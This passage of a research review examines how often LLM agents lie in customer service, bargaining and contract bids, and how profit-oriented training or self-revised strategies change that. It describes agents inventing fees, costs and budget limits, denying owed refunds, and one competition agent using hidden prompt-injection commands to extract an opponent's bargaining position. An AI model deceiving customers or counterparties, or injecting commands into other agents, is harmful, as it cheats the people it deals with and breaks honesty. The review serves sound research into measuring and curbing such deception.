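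GPT-5.1 judged the conversations. To mark a lie, it had to quote the false statement, and a program checked that the agent had written those words. On 60 examples that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs about 93% of the time. Pushing store credit with true but one-sided statements didn't count as a lie, so the results leave out some conduct that would count as misrepresentation in this report.

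The table shows how often eight of the models lied when the company owed the customer something. Each figure averages three sets of conversations, with customers who began with low, medium or high trust in the agent.

| Model | Lied under the incentive alone | Lied when ordered to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.6% | 83.3% |
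| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34.0% | 97.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 86.4% |

On average, the 18 models lied in about 24% of cases under the incentive and 69% under the order. When the agents had no conflict of interest, none of the 16 models with published figures lied in more than 2.1% of cases, so ignorance and carelessness explain little of the lying.

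The models rank differently under the two prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than any other model under the incentive, but nine models lied more than it did under the order. Thirteen models lied in over 80% of cases when ordered to, but their rates under the incentive ranged from 3.6% to 53.1%. The order mainly tests whether a model will refuse, and the sample replies mean it doesn't have to make up a lie itself. The incentive tests whether it will choose to lie when that would help. A company that looked only at the results under the order would consider MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about equally risky, although MiniMax-M2.7 rarely lied without an order and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half of cases.

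These rates include invented fees and deadlines, which the opening question didn't cover. For 15 models, the researchers also calculated a narrower rate, counting lies only in conversations where the agent never told the customer about the remedy the company owed. This reduced the average under the incentive from 21.9% to 14.7%. In the excluded conversations, the agent lied about something but also disclosed the remedy at some point.

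Agents lied about equally often to customers who started out trusting and those who started out suspicious, but the lies succeeded more often with trusting customers. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies under the incentive succeeded with suspicious customers, compared with 58% with trusting ones. A lie normally counted as successful only if the customer didn't detect it and the company kept what it owed. Since a language model played the customer, these percentages may not apply to people.

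### Rewarding the refund

The researchers also tried to make Llama-3.1-8B more honest through further training (fine-tuning). They had it produce many conversations, kept the ones in which the customer received what the company owed, and trained it to imitate those. On new cases, its rate of lying under the incentive fell from 51% to 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 3 to 18 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small.

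This training rewarded refunds, whether or not the messages were truthful. Lying may have fallen because an agent that grants a refund doesn't have to justify a denial. When the researchers instead selected conversations that the judge had marked as free of lies, the rate hardly changed (from 47% to 45%), possibly because 70% of the model's original conversations already passed that test, so the selection gave it less to learn.

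That second kind of training may also have made the model's remaining lies more effective. In conversations without a conflict of interest, 76% of them succeeded, up from 41% before. Training that selected for lies had almost the same effect, so exposure to the selected conversations may matter more than which behavior the researchers meant to reward.

The larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, also lied slightly less after honesty training, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Training either model to favor the company didn't clearly increase its lying. The training used little data and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so heavier training might have a larger effect in either direction.

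### Buyers who pretend to expect poor sales

In most negotiations, private information is harder to check than a customer-service rule that the customer can look up. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a shop that buys stock from a supplier and knows better than the supplier how much it can sell. They ran 9,840 negotiations with models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the 2,160 core negotiations, each of nine models bargained against a copy of itself.

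The supplier makes each unit for $30 and the shop sells it for $60. The shop knows whether demand will be high (averaging 80 units) or low (averaging 40), while the supplier considers both equally likely. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, with a written message, and both get nothing if they haven't agreed after ten rounds. The prompts gave the agents the payoff formulas but didn't tell them which contract to offer or when to reveal demand.

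A buyer with high demand (a "high type") may want to pass for one with low demand (a "low type"), because the supplier will then expect less money from the deal. We can work out when this pays. The best order is 80 units for a high type and 40 for a low type. Because demand varies, the buyer expects to sell about 76 of the 80 units or 36 of the 40. This makes the deal worth about $2,161 with high demand and $961 with low demand.

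Suppose the supplier always demands the same share of what it thinks the deal is worth, and a high type who pretends to be a low type must order 40 units.

| Supplier's share | High type's gain if honest | High type's gain if it poses as a low type |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,080 | $720 |
| 80% | $432 | $432 |
| 90% | $216 | $335 |

If the buyer and supplier split the gain evenly, a high-type buyer that poses as a low type loses more from the smaller order than it saves on the price. Posing is profitable only if the supplier would otherwise take more than about 80% of the gain.

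To see whether buyers did this, Liang and Xu had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each buyer's messages and private reasoning and classify every turn. In an average negotiation, high types posed as low types in 13.8% of turns, while low types posed as high types in 1.3%. A low type gains nothing by posing as a high type, so the 1.3% roughly indicates how often confusion or misclassification causes a turn to be labelled as posing. The difference between the two rates is consistent with incentives influencing the buyers.

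A second comparison, in which Liang and Xu varied how much each side lost by waiting, fits bargaining theory less well. An impatient buyer is in a weak position, so the theory predicts that impatient high types will pose as low types more often. They did so less often, in 9.2% of turns when only the buyer was very impatient, compared with 17.8% when both sides were patient. The models seem to have identified which lie could help them, but not when it would help.

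They probably had little to gain from it anyway. Buyers received 53.5% of the gains on average, and 40.2% when they were much less patient than the supplier. At those shares, a high type who kept up the pretence through to a 40-unit order would have lost money, according to the simple calculation above. Most high types evidently didn't go that far, because their final orders averaged only 7.1% below the best quantity.

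The more capable models posed as another type of buyer more often. The rate averaged 11.1% for the three flagship models, 6.9% for the middle tier and 4.5% for the weakest, counting buyers of both types. The weaker models may have tried it less because it takes some understanding of what the supplier will infer.

The 13.8% figure includes turns in which the buyer's reasoning revealed the strategy. In a separate classification of the public messages alone, 4.0% of high types' turns and 1.4% of low types' contained false signals about demand. High types withheld information about demand far more often, in 47.8% of turns.

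Liang and Xu also compared what both sides wrote publicly with their private reasoning. They found false claims about constraints, such as a budget limit that didn't exist, in 9.4% of turns, and understated profits in 14.1%. In 56.5%, an agent appealed to fairness while reasoning only about its own interest. That last figure is weak evidence of lying, since a selfish agent can propose a fair deal. Liang and Xu call all these figures exploratory because no human checked the classifications.

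The study also included a version in which agents could exchange offers but not messages. The buyers' average share barely changed, rising from 53.5% to 54.8%, but the effect varied by model. Buyers using GPT-4o-mini received 39.8% with messages and 64.1% without them, so that model's sellers apparently gained from talking. The comparison doesn't show whether they gained from false claims or ordinary persuasion.

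### A false cost and a lost sale

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when negotiating agents start out knowing more about each other. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and told each agent to maximize its own gain. They measured the results and didn't count lies, but published several complete conversations.

In one of these, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4 to a GPT-5.1 buyer who valued it at 26.6. Each knew only its own number. The buyer opened at 23.3. The seller replied that its cost was higher than that and asked for 45. The buyer offered 25, which would have given the seller a profit of 2.6. The seller calculated this profit correctly in its private reasoning and decided to "push higher", but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer inferred that the seller's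 cost was probably a little above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller rejected it, again saying the price was below its cost, and both got nothing.

The seller's conduct makes some sense up to the last step. The agents had been told that costs and values could each be anything from 20 to 100, so a buyer who offered 25 might well have been able to pay 34. The linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer sale wouldn't have produced a deal here either, because it requires the buyer's value to exceed the seller's cost by at least a quarter of the range, or 20, and the actual gap was 4.2.

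The final rejection is harder to explain, because no further offers were possible and accepting 26 would have earned the seller 3.6. The false claim alone therefore didn't block the trade. It may even have worked, since the buyer raised its offer after hearing it, but the seller rejected the better price. Perhaps the seller stuck to its false claim when it should have dropped it.

It could also have been a mistake. In other negotiations against a copy of itself, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a price at which it would lose money, and in 11 of those cases it recommended rejecting the price in its written explanation. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the conversation doesn't prove either intent to deceive or an effect on the buyer.

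When agents know more, they can catch some misleading claims. In a trade between two copies of GPT-5.1 that knew each other's exact values, one agent called a counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised that agent's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even deal. In another negotiation, GPT-5.1 claimed that no trade could benefit both sides. A Gemini model challenged this and secured the trade with the highest possible total gain.

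### When disclosure helps

If both sides know all the costs and values, nobody can lie about them successfully. Erdogan and colleagues' main experiments show that this doesn't always lead to better outcomes. They compared three levels of information in three markets, using copies of the same model in all roles:

- In trade, two agents exchange goods. With coarse information, each also knows how the other ranks the goods, and with full information it knows the exact values.
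- In bargaining, a buyer and a seller negotiate one price. With coarse information, they know that some price would benefit both, and with full information they know both limits.
- In an auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price. With coarse information, they know the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs, and with full information they know the numbers.

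At the lowest level, agents knew only their own values or costs. The researchers supplied all of this information, so it was always true.

The table shows some of the effects of moving from coarse to full information. For trade and auctions, it gives the share of the possible gains that the agents achieved. For bargaining, it gives a score that is 1 for an even split, lower for an uneven one and 0 if there is no deal.

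| Market | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Bargaining | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |

In trade, exact values helped the models that had been missing good exchanges. GPT-6 Sol already found nearly all of these exchanges with coarse information, and used the exact values to demand more for itself. For example, an agent might replace an offer to swap two units for two with a demand for two units in return for one, which raises its own gain but lowers the total gain. In markets that gave the second agent more room for such demands, GPT-6 Sol made an average of 1.50 of them per negotiation with full information, up from 0.63 with coarse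 information. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, good exchanges were harder to find, and full information improved the results of nine of the ten models.

In bargaining, full information often made deals more likely but less fair. With full information, Grok 4.7 reached a deal in every negotiation, compared with 80% with coarse information, but the fairness score among its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. A score of 0.17 corresponds to one side taking about 95% of the gain. As in the rice sale, an agent that knows the other side's limit can insist on a price close to it.

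Full information did the most harm in auctions, where it lowered the gains of nine of the ten models. Sellers who could see the buyers' values asked for more, and buyers who could see the sellers' costs generally offered less. Nobody could revise a price, so profitable sales fell through. Buyers and sellers shaded their prices in the same way as in the sealed-offer sale, but here they did so without private information.

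Disclosure helps most in cases like the lost sale. When GPT-5.1 bargained with Claude Sonnet 5, full information raised their score by 0.60 compared with coarse information if the possible gain was small, but lowered it by 0.25 if the gain was large. A false limit is most likely to prevent a deal when the two true limits are close together. When they are further apart, agents can exaggerate and still agree, and knowing the true limits mostly helps one of them take more.

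The researchers also tried giving the information to a mediator, another copy of the model instructed to maximize the total gain. When the mediator had exact values, its proposals came close to the maximum in the four models tested, and the traders accepted them. The mediator resembles the trusted broker in bargaining theory, but this setup doesn't solve the problem of honesty, because the researchers supplied the true values. A real mediator would have to ask agents who might gain by lying.

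### When people write the prompts

In these experiments, researchers wrote one prompt for each role. A competition at MIT instead tested the instructions people give an agent when they want it to win. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. A later account of the competition, which Liang and Xu cite, reports 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.

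Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on how much they gained, how much both sides gained together, how quickly they agreed and how satisfied the other side was. Nobody checked whether the agents' statements were true, so the competition can't show how often they lied. Any lie might also have come from the person who wrote the agent's prompt rather than from the model.

The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate how strongly each prompt encouraged warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals and left their partners more satisfied, but gained less from each deal. Agents with more dominant prompts gained more per deal.

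The agent that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, a technique that works only on machines. Its messages contained hidden commands that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. When the other agent later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation author Chris Voss. A study that counted only false statements could miss this deception, because Inject+Voss obtained the truth from its opponent by disguising a command as part of the conversation.

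Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 4% for its partners' satisfaction, which badly hurt its overall result. The best overall agent privately prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and had safeguards against revealing it. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the top 7% for value claimed and the top 3% for satisfaction.

Scoring satisfaction penalized a form of exploitation that the other agents evidently disliked, but it wouldn't necessarily penalize a lie that nobody noticed. LyingAgent's fixed-pie lie, for instance, didn't clearly reduce people's goodwill toward it.

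### Real goods and commercial negotiators

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long experiment called Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded its employees' belongings. About 70 people told their agents what they wanted to buy or sell, what prices they hoped for and how they wanted to negotiate. According to Erdogan and colleagues' summary, the agents then posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 without further help. The employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

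Liang and Xu add that more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones. Neither summary gives figures on how truthful the agents were. Even with such figures, emergent lies would be hard to tell from instructed ones, because each employee could choose a bargaining style. The participants were also colleagues who would meet again, which may have made them less likely to ask for sharp tactics.

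Companies already use automated negotiators on a much larger scale. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, which would take its staff too long to do one by one. Liang and Xu also name Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit, whose software manages purchasing negotiations for large companies such as Boeing and BP. Another agent they name, FishBargain, haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese second-hand market Xianyu.

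These examples show that the technology is in use. Liang and Xu describe what the products do and who buys them, but do not measure whether the products' messages are true. Their laboratory results may not apply to these products either, because commercial systems often add approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off, which Liang and Xu deliberately left out of their experiments. Such controls might stop an agent from accepting a bad contract but still let it invent a rival offer.

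Vaccaro and colleagues note that the person who wrote Inject+Voss reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation tools to major corporations. This shows that someone in the business knows how well prompt injection can work, but not that the company uses it.

### Does "maximize profit" give permission to lie?

An agent told to get the best possible deal might reasonably conclude that its operator wants it to bluff. The prompts in several of these experiments make that conclusion easy to reach. KnownLieBench told agents to avoid a refund "by any means available". Erdogan and colleagues told agents in the bargaining game that they would get no extra reward for fairness. In the trading game, the instructions described the agents' statements as unverified cheap talk and advised them to answer questions only as far as was "strategically appropriate". Human players given the same instructions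 might also treat bluffing as part of the game.

The false cost claim is easier to excuse because both agents had the same instructions and neither had a special reason to trust the other. Carson's defense of bluffing between people who expect it could therefore apply. It doesn't apply to KnownLieBench, where the lies concern what a law or policy entitles the customer to. The customer hasn't agreed to an exchange in which bluffing is expected, and is no less deceived because the company permits the lie.

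The wording alone also can't explain the results, because models responded to it differently. In the cases where the company owed the customer something, the judge found no lies by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini or GLM-5.2 under the incentive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of them with the same private note. But we can't tell from these differences whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro took the note as permission or would have lied even without the phrase "by any means".

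The honest control in KnownLieBench also leaves this question open, because it both removed the business incentive and told the agent to resolve the request "accurately and per policy". The low rate of lying in the control could come from either change or from both.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the prompt one sentence at a time. One group of agents would get the incentive without "by any means", another would get the incentive plus a plain instruction not to make false statements, and a third would get neither an incentive nor a request for accuracy. If the plain instruction stopped the lying, an operator could prevent much of it with a better prompt. Otherwise, the developer would have to change the model.

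## Language models optimised for profit

A developer who wants a tougher negotiator can change the prompt or use reinforcement learning to train the model for profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small language model this way and compared its honesty before and after. They also ran the same game with five models that had not been trained for profit, which provides a baseline for how such agents behave.

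### Untrained models haggling over groceries

In the game, a buyer and a seller negotiate over a cheap item such as rice, bread or bananas. Each round works like the sealed-offer sale, except that both sides also send a short message. If their offers don't meet, they try again, for up to six rounds. If they never agree, both get nothing. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's.

Each model bargained against a copy of itself 320 times, 80 times in each of four conditions: both sides knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each side knew only its own. An agent that didn't know its partner's limit still knew the range that limit came from. The prompt gave each agent a short persona, such as a market vendor hoping for a modest profit, but didn't suggest misleading anyone.

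The judge, GPT-5.2, received each conversation and both true limits. It scored honesty from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. The table covers the two conditions in which only one side knew both limits.

| Model | Honesty of informed seller | Uninformed buyer's share of surplus | Honesty of informed buyer | Uninformed seller's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 70% | 1.02 | 68% |
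| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 69% | 1.01 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 66% | 1.16 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 59% | 1.26 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 58% | 1.23 | 64% |

All the informed agents averaged close to 1, the score for claims that are misleading but technically true. Some claims were simply false. In a negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could have gone as low as $1.32 for a loaf of bread. It said that $1.50 barely covered the flour and its time, and later that it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer paid $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus.

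On average, though, the informed side got the worse deal in every model, whichever role it played. Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that bargaining theory predicts the opposite. The results they cite assume that the informed side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or show its strength by holding out. Here both sides made their last offers simultaneously, so neither could give the other a final price to accept or refuse. The experimental finding is still surprising, but it doesn't cleanly refute the theory.

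Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with an extreme offer and the informed side made concessions towards it. Not knowing the other side's limit may make such offers easier. A rice seller who knows that the buyer can pay at most $2.40 has little reason to ask for $3.00, but a seller who knows only that the limit is between $2.10 and $3.00 might try it. Elsewhere they instead attribute the uneven prices to credulous partners making concessions. Uninformed agents did score slightly above neutral for credulity (2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale), but they also got the better deals, so their credulity can't explain the prices.

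The baseline doesn't show whether lying increases profit, because each model played both sides and its average share was bound to be about half, however honest it was. The judge also didn't score the condition in which both sides knew both limits. That would have been a useful control, because an agent gains nothing by misstating a limit that its partner already knows.

### Training on one's own share

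For the training, Miceli-Barone and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off to save computing time. They rewarded it only with its own share of the surplus. For a buyer, this is

reward = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit),

and for a seller the numerator is the price minus the seller's limit. With limits of $2.00 and $1.00, a buyer who paid $1.30 would earn 0.7. A failed negotiation earned 0, and the messages affected the reward only through the price.

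In each training step, the model attempted 64 sales 16 times each. The procedure ranked the 16 attempts at each sale by reward and made the words used in the better attempts more likely. The researchers tried two versions of this method, GRPO and CISPO, which restrict the size of each update in different ways. They trained buyers against an untrained seller, and sellers against an untrained buyer. During training, the learning agent had access to both sides' limits, while its partner had access only to its own.

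They then compared each trained agent with the original model on the same sales. The first three columns of figures below come from the condition used in training. The last column comes from sales in which the partner also knew both limits. Price shifts are measured in the trained agent's favor, as fractions of the surplus.

| Trained agent | Price shift | Change in its own share | Change in its honesty | Price shift when partner knew both limits |
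|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 | 0.31 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 | 0.29 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 | 0.37 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 | 0.48 |

In a rice sale with a surplus of $1.00, a shift of 0.45 would move the price by 45 cents. The agents' own shares rose by less than the price shifts, partly because tougher agents lost deals. The CISPO seller's agreement rate fell by 28 percentage points. When this seller reached a deal, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer, which had kept 63% of the surplus when facing an untrained seller, now lost a little money on average.

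When neither side knew the other's limit, training reduced the sellers' honesty even more, by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO. The trained sellers again charged higher prices, but they lost so many deals that they earned less overall than before training.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model in both roles by having it play against itself, but this didn't lead to an even split. When only the buyer knew both limits, the price moved towards the seller by about a fifth of the surplus, and the CISPO version captured 83% of the possible gains, down from 90% before training. No deal had to fail in this game, whereas some must in the sealed-offer equilibrium. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers' honesty fell by 0.24 to 0.43, while buyers' changed little.

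### False statements or hard offers?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that deception emerged from the pursuit of profit alone, but their example of self-play suggests a more complicated explanation. An untrained buyer and seller negotiate over a bag of salt worth $6.17 to the buyer and $4.52 to the seller. The buyer immediately bids the full $6.17, the seller asks for $5.50, and they trade at $5.84. The judge gives both agents a neutral 2 for honesty.

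After training, the buyer opens at $5.50 and the seller at $7.00, and they trade at $6.50 in the second round. The messages have hardly changed, and in the first round the seller says, much as before, that it wants a fair price "that benefits both parties". The judge now gives the seller 0, the score for an outright lie about its lowest price, although this message doesn't state one. The paper doesn't print the second round, so the seller may have lied then. But an inflated demand with a polite message is mostly hard bargaining, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that the offers changed rather than the language.

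The price of $6.50 is also hard to attribute to a lie about the seller's costs. The price is the midpoint of two offers that have met or crossed, so the buyer must have bid at least $6.50 for salt it valued at $6.17. No claim about the seller's costs could make that a good purchase, so the price is better explained by the buyer agent being bad at refusing.

The last column of the table is stronger evidence, because it covers every sale in which the partner knew the true limit. A false limit can't fool such a partner, yet trained sellers shifted the price by as much as they did with an uninformed partner, and trained buyers by about two thirds as much. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from making harder offers to a weak opponent. Misleading messages may explain the remaining third of the buyers' shift, but the buyers had also trained specifically with uninformed partners.

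The honesty scores also have problems. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report no human check of the judge, and two of their published examples, both from untrained models, are hard to reconcile. A GPT-5.2 salt seller with a true limit of $0.88 said that the lowest price that would cover its cost was $0.95. The judge gave it 1, the score for agents that do not technically lie. A Qwen3.5-9B rice seller with a limit of $2.08 cited a market rate of $2.65 and called the buyer's price "a bit tight". It received 0, although it never named a minimum. Perhaps the judge scored the salt seller higher because the overstatement was only seven cents.

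Honesty scores also changed for untrained agents. Untrained buyers scored 0.16 to 0.20 higher than before when facing the CISPO seller, and untrained sellers scored 0.10 to 0.12 lower when facing the CISPO buyer. These agents may have spoken differently to a tougher partner, or the judge may have scored similar messages differently because the prices beside them had changed. The trained sellers' scores fell by much more than this, so their decline is probably real. The trained buyers' scores fell by about 0.2 when neither side knew the other's limit, which is less convincing evidence of a real decline.

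An average also doesn't show what changed. A drop of 0.35 could mean that about a third of the buyers' conversations went from withholding information to making misleading claims, or that about a sixth went from withholding information to outright lies. Researchers could find out which happened by comparing every explicit claim about a limit or cost with the true number. They could also have the judge score the messages with the offers removed. If the honesty score still fell by as much, the training would have changed what the agents said as well as what they offered.

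### Agents that rewrite their own strategy

Agents can also adapt without changes to the underlying model. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts and then revise their own written instructions. Two bidders get the client's requirements, and each also gets a private profile of its skills, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, gets only the bidders' statements. Another copy of GPT-4o compares what the bidders say with their profiles and counts the false statements.

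In one of the 50 scenarios, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge at least $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other could finish in 10 days but needs at least $6,500. Neither can honestly meet both requirements, so each has a reason to misstate its price or deadline.

The default prompt instructed bidders to highlight their strengths and persuade the client. A second prompt also allowed them to misrepresent their costs or capabilities if that helped them win. After a session, the agent learned whether it had won, considered why, and wrote a new strategy. The published results compare agents before and after one such revision.

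| Model | Sessions with a false claim, no permission | Sessions with a false claim, with permission | Turns with a false claim, no permission | Turns with a false claim, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% → 94% | 94% → 98% | 52% → 68% | 70% → 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% → 92% | 92% → 94% | 40% → 60% | 66% → 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88% → 92% | 94% → 96% | 44% → 56% | 64% → 70% |
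| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 98% → 96% | 64% → 78% | 78% → 86% |
| Grok-4 | 86% → 90% | 90% → 90% | 36% → 48% | 50% → 64% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90% → 96% | 94% → 98% | 54% → 70% | 72% → 82% |

Most bidders lied without permission even before they had revised anything. The revision mainly made them lie in more of their turns. Averaged over the six models, agents without permission made false claims in 48% of turns before the revision and 63% after it, almost as high as the 67% for unrevised agents with permission.

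The counts have better support than Miceli-Barone and colleagues' honesty scores. Two people independently reviewed 50 sessions, and their judgements of which turns were deceptive closely matched GPT-4o's. However, the figures before revision are the same as those for bidders that made a single proposal. With only one turn per session, the share of sessions and the share of turns containing a false claim should be equal, but they differ widely, and the difference remains unexplained.

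It is also unclear whether the extra lies won the contracts. Without permission, the average win rate rose from 6% to 37%, but the number of false claims per session rose only from 3.3 to 3.7. The revised bidders may instead have learned to address the client's requirements more directly. The low starting rate is also odd, because the client's published prompt asked it to name one of the two bidders as the winner, yet before revision they together won at most 16% of the contracts in any pairing.

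Ying and colleagues also steered some revisions towards honesty by warning the agents not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. They tested this with three models on ten scenarios. Gemini won every contract, so the guidance evidently didn't prevent success. But the agents still made false claims in about 40% of turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more than five per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that revised freely. The prompt in these tests still permitted misrepresentation, which conflicted with the guidance.

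Letting the bidders question each other's claims over several turns didn't stop the lying either. Between 80% and 92% of sessions still contained a false claim when the prompt did not include permission to lie.

Agents that revised freely seem to have known they were deceiving others. When asked afterwards whether they had deceived anyone, they acknowledged every case that the auditor had found. When given guidance that encouraged deception, Gemini and Qwen failed to acknowledge about 30% of their cases. These tests also gave agents permission to deceive, so they are better evidence that the false claims were deliberate than that they were emergent.

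Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that rare alternatives cannot displace it once it is common. Testing this would require many agents revising their strategies over many rounds, with some honest newcomers among them. In the main experiment, only one of the two bidders revised its strategy, and only once.

This is almost certainly the simulated tender described in a September 2026 Reuters article, *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). Agents running on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot models lied about their capabilities to win a contract, and lied more when told to try again. *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Reuters review and adds the details needed to identify the study. The institutions, the month, the three models and the starting rates of 88% and 84%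 all match.

Stan's summary also says that lying increased by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents learned from earlier rounds. This is misleading next to the starting rates, since adding 20 points to DeepSeek's 84% would give more than 100%. The figure matches the increase in the share of turns with a false claim, whereas the 88% and 84% are shares of sessions. Measured by session, the three models' rates rose by only 4 to 8 points.

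### Two negotiators trained on verifiable gains

Two other studies from 2026 trained negotiators on verifiable rewards, which a program can calculate from the final deal without a human or an LLM judge. In April, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a mid-sized Qwen model to buy Amazon products from an untrained copy of itself (*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). The reward was again the buyer's share of the surplus, with a penalty of 1 for offering more than its budget. In August, Hua, Huang and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on six tasks, including second-hand sales, job offers, meeting times and the 2017 task of dividing books, hats and balls (*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*).

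The table shows some of the gains. All scores have a maximum of 1, but they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Before training | After training | Stronger general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon goods, untrained Qwen seller | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.40 (GPT-5.4) |
| Amazon goods, GPT-5.4 seller | −0.27 | 0.41 | 0.18 (GPT-5.4) |
| Craigslist goods | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.75 (GPT-5.5) |
| Marketplace purchases | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.99 (GPT-5.5) |
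| Books, hats and balls | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 (GPT-5.5) |

Liu and colleagues report that their buyer first learned to open with much lower offers. These became so low that many negotiations failed, and the buyer then raised them. In the second half of training, it lowered its opening offers again, but kept the seller negotiating for longer and still reached a deal about 90% of the time.

One pair of conversations shows what the longer talks could involve. A cologne has a list price of $70, the seller's cost is $23.24, and the buyer's budget is $56. The untrained buyer offers $50, then truthfully calls $56 its maximum and pays it. The trained buyer opens at $10, pleading a tight budget, and raises its offer to $25. When the seller asks for $35, the buyer notes in its private reasoning that this is within its budget. It then offers $30 and says it can "go no higher". The seller accepts, and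 the buyer keeps 79% of the surplus.

The buyer did not misstate its maximum by mistake, since its true limit was in the prompt and it had just used that limit in its reasoning. Liu and colleagues present the statement as persuasive framing and do not discuss whether it was true. The buyer's opening, however, was not emergent. It closely follows a sample message in the prompt that pleaded a tight budget and asked for a price of $10. The prompt contains no similar example for the false maximum.

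The untrained seller also bluffed, saying that it couldn't go below $30, so a single pair of conversations can't show that training made false limits more common. Finding out would require counting false limits across the test negotiations, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

Hua and colleagues report that in the Craigslist task, the untrained buyer tended to open at the price it hoped to pay, and mentioned that price in 53% of its messages. For one item listed at $275, it offered its target of $209 and paid the full price. The trained buyer opened at $150, refused $250 and paid $190.

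Hua and colleagues trained this buyer first to imitate example negotiations and then with reinforcement learning, which helps to separate the effects of imitation and reward. After imitation training, the buyer mentioned its target in only 1% of messages, and its references to market prices rose from 4% of messages to 30%. The buyer had no information about comparable prices, so it invented at least some of these references. Reinforcement learning then increased firm language, such as "final offer", from 3% of messages to 23%.

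Much of this change is concealment, which a shopper might reasonably want. In the Marketplace task, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its limit or budget, and training almost eliminated this. The reward depended only on the price, so it did not favour silence over stating a false limit. Hua and colleagues treat the invented market prices as a limitation of their method, but they counted how often the agent made such claims without measuring how often the claims were false.

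Neither study systematically checked whether the agents' claims were true, although both had the data for a basic check. A program given the buyer's budget can flag any lower figure the buyer presents as its maximum. It can also flag a "final offer" that the same agent later improves. Claims about market prices are harder to check, but if the prompt contains no market prices, any specific figure an agent cites is at least unsupported.

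### The limits of penalising drift

Developers often add a drift penalty, which discourages the trained model from assigning words very different probabilities than the original model would. The 2017 agents' developers mixed imitation updates into the reinforcement learning for a similar reason. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a drift penalty and stress that honesty fell despite it.

However, their penalty was very weak, with a weight of 0.001 that they never varied. In the usual form of this method, if the trained model makes a word ten times as likely as the original did, the penalty for that word is about 0.001 × log(10), or 0.002. Training raises the probability of the words in the best of 16 attempts at a sale with a strength of about 1.6, several hundred times the penalty. Liu and colleagues set the weight to zero, so neither study tested the effect of a strong penalty.

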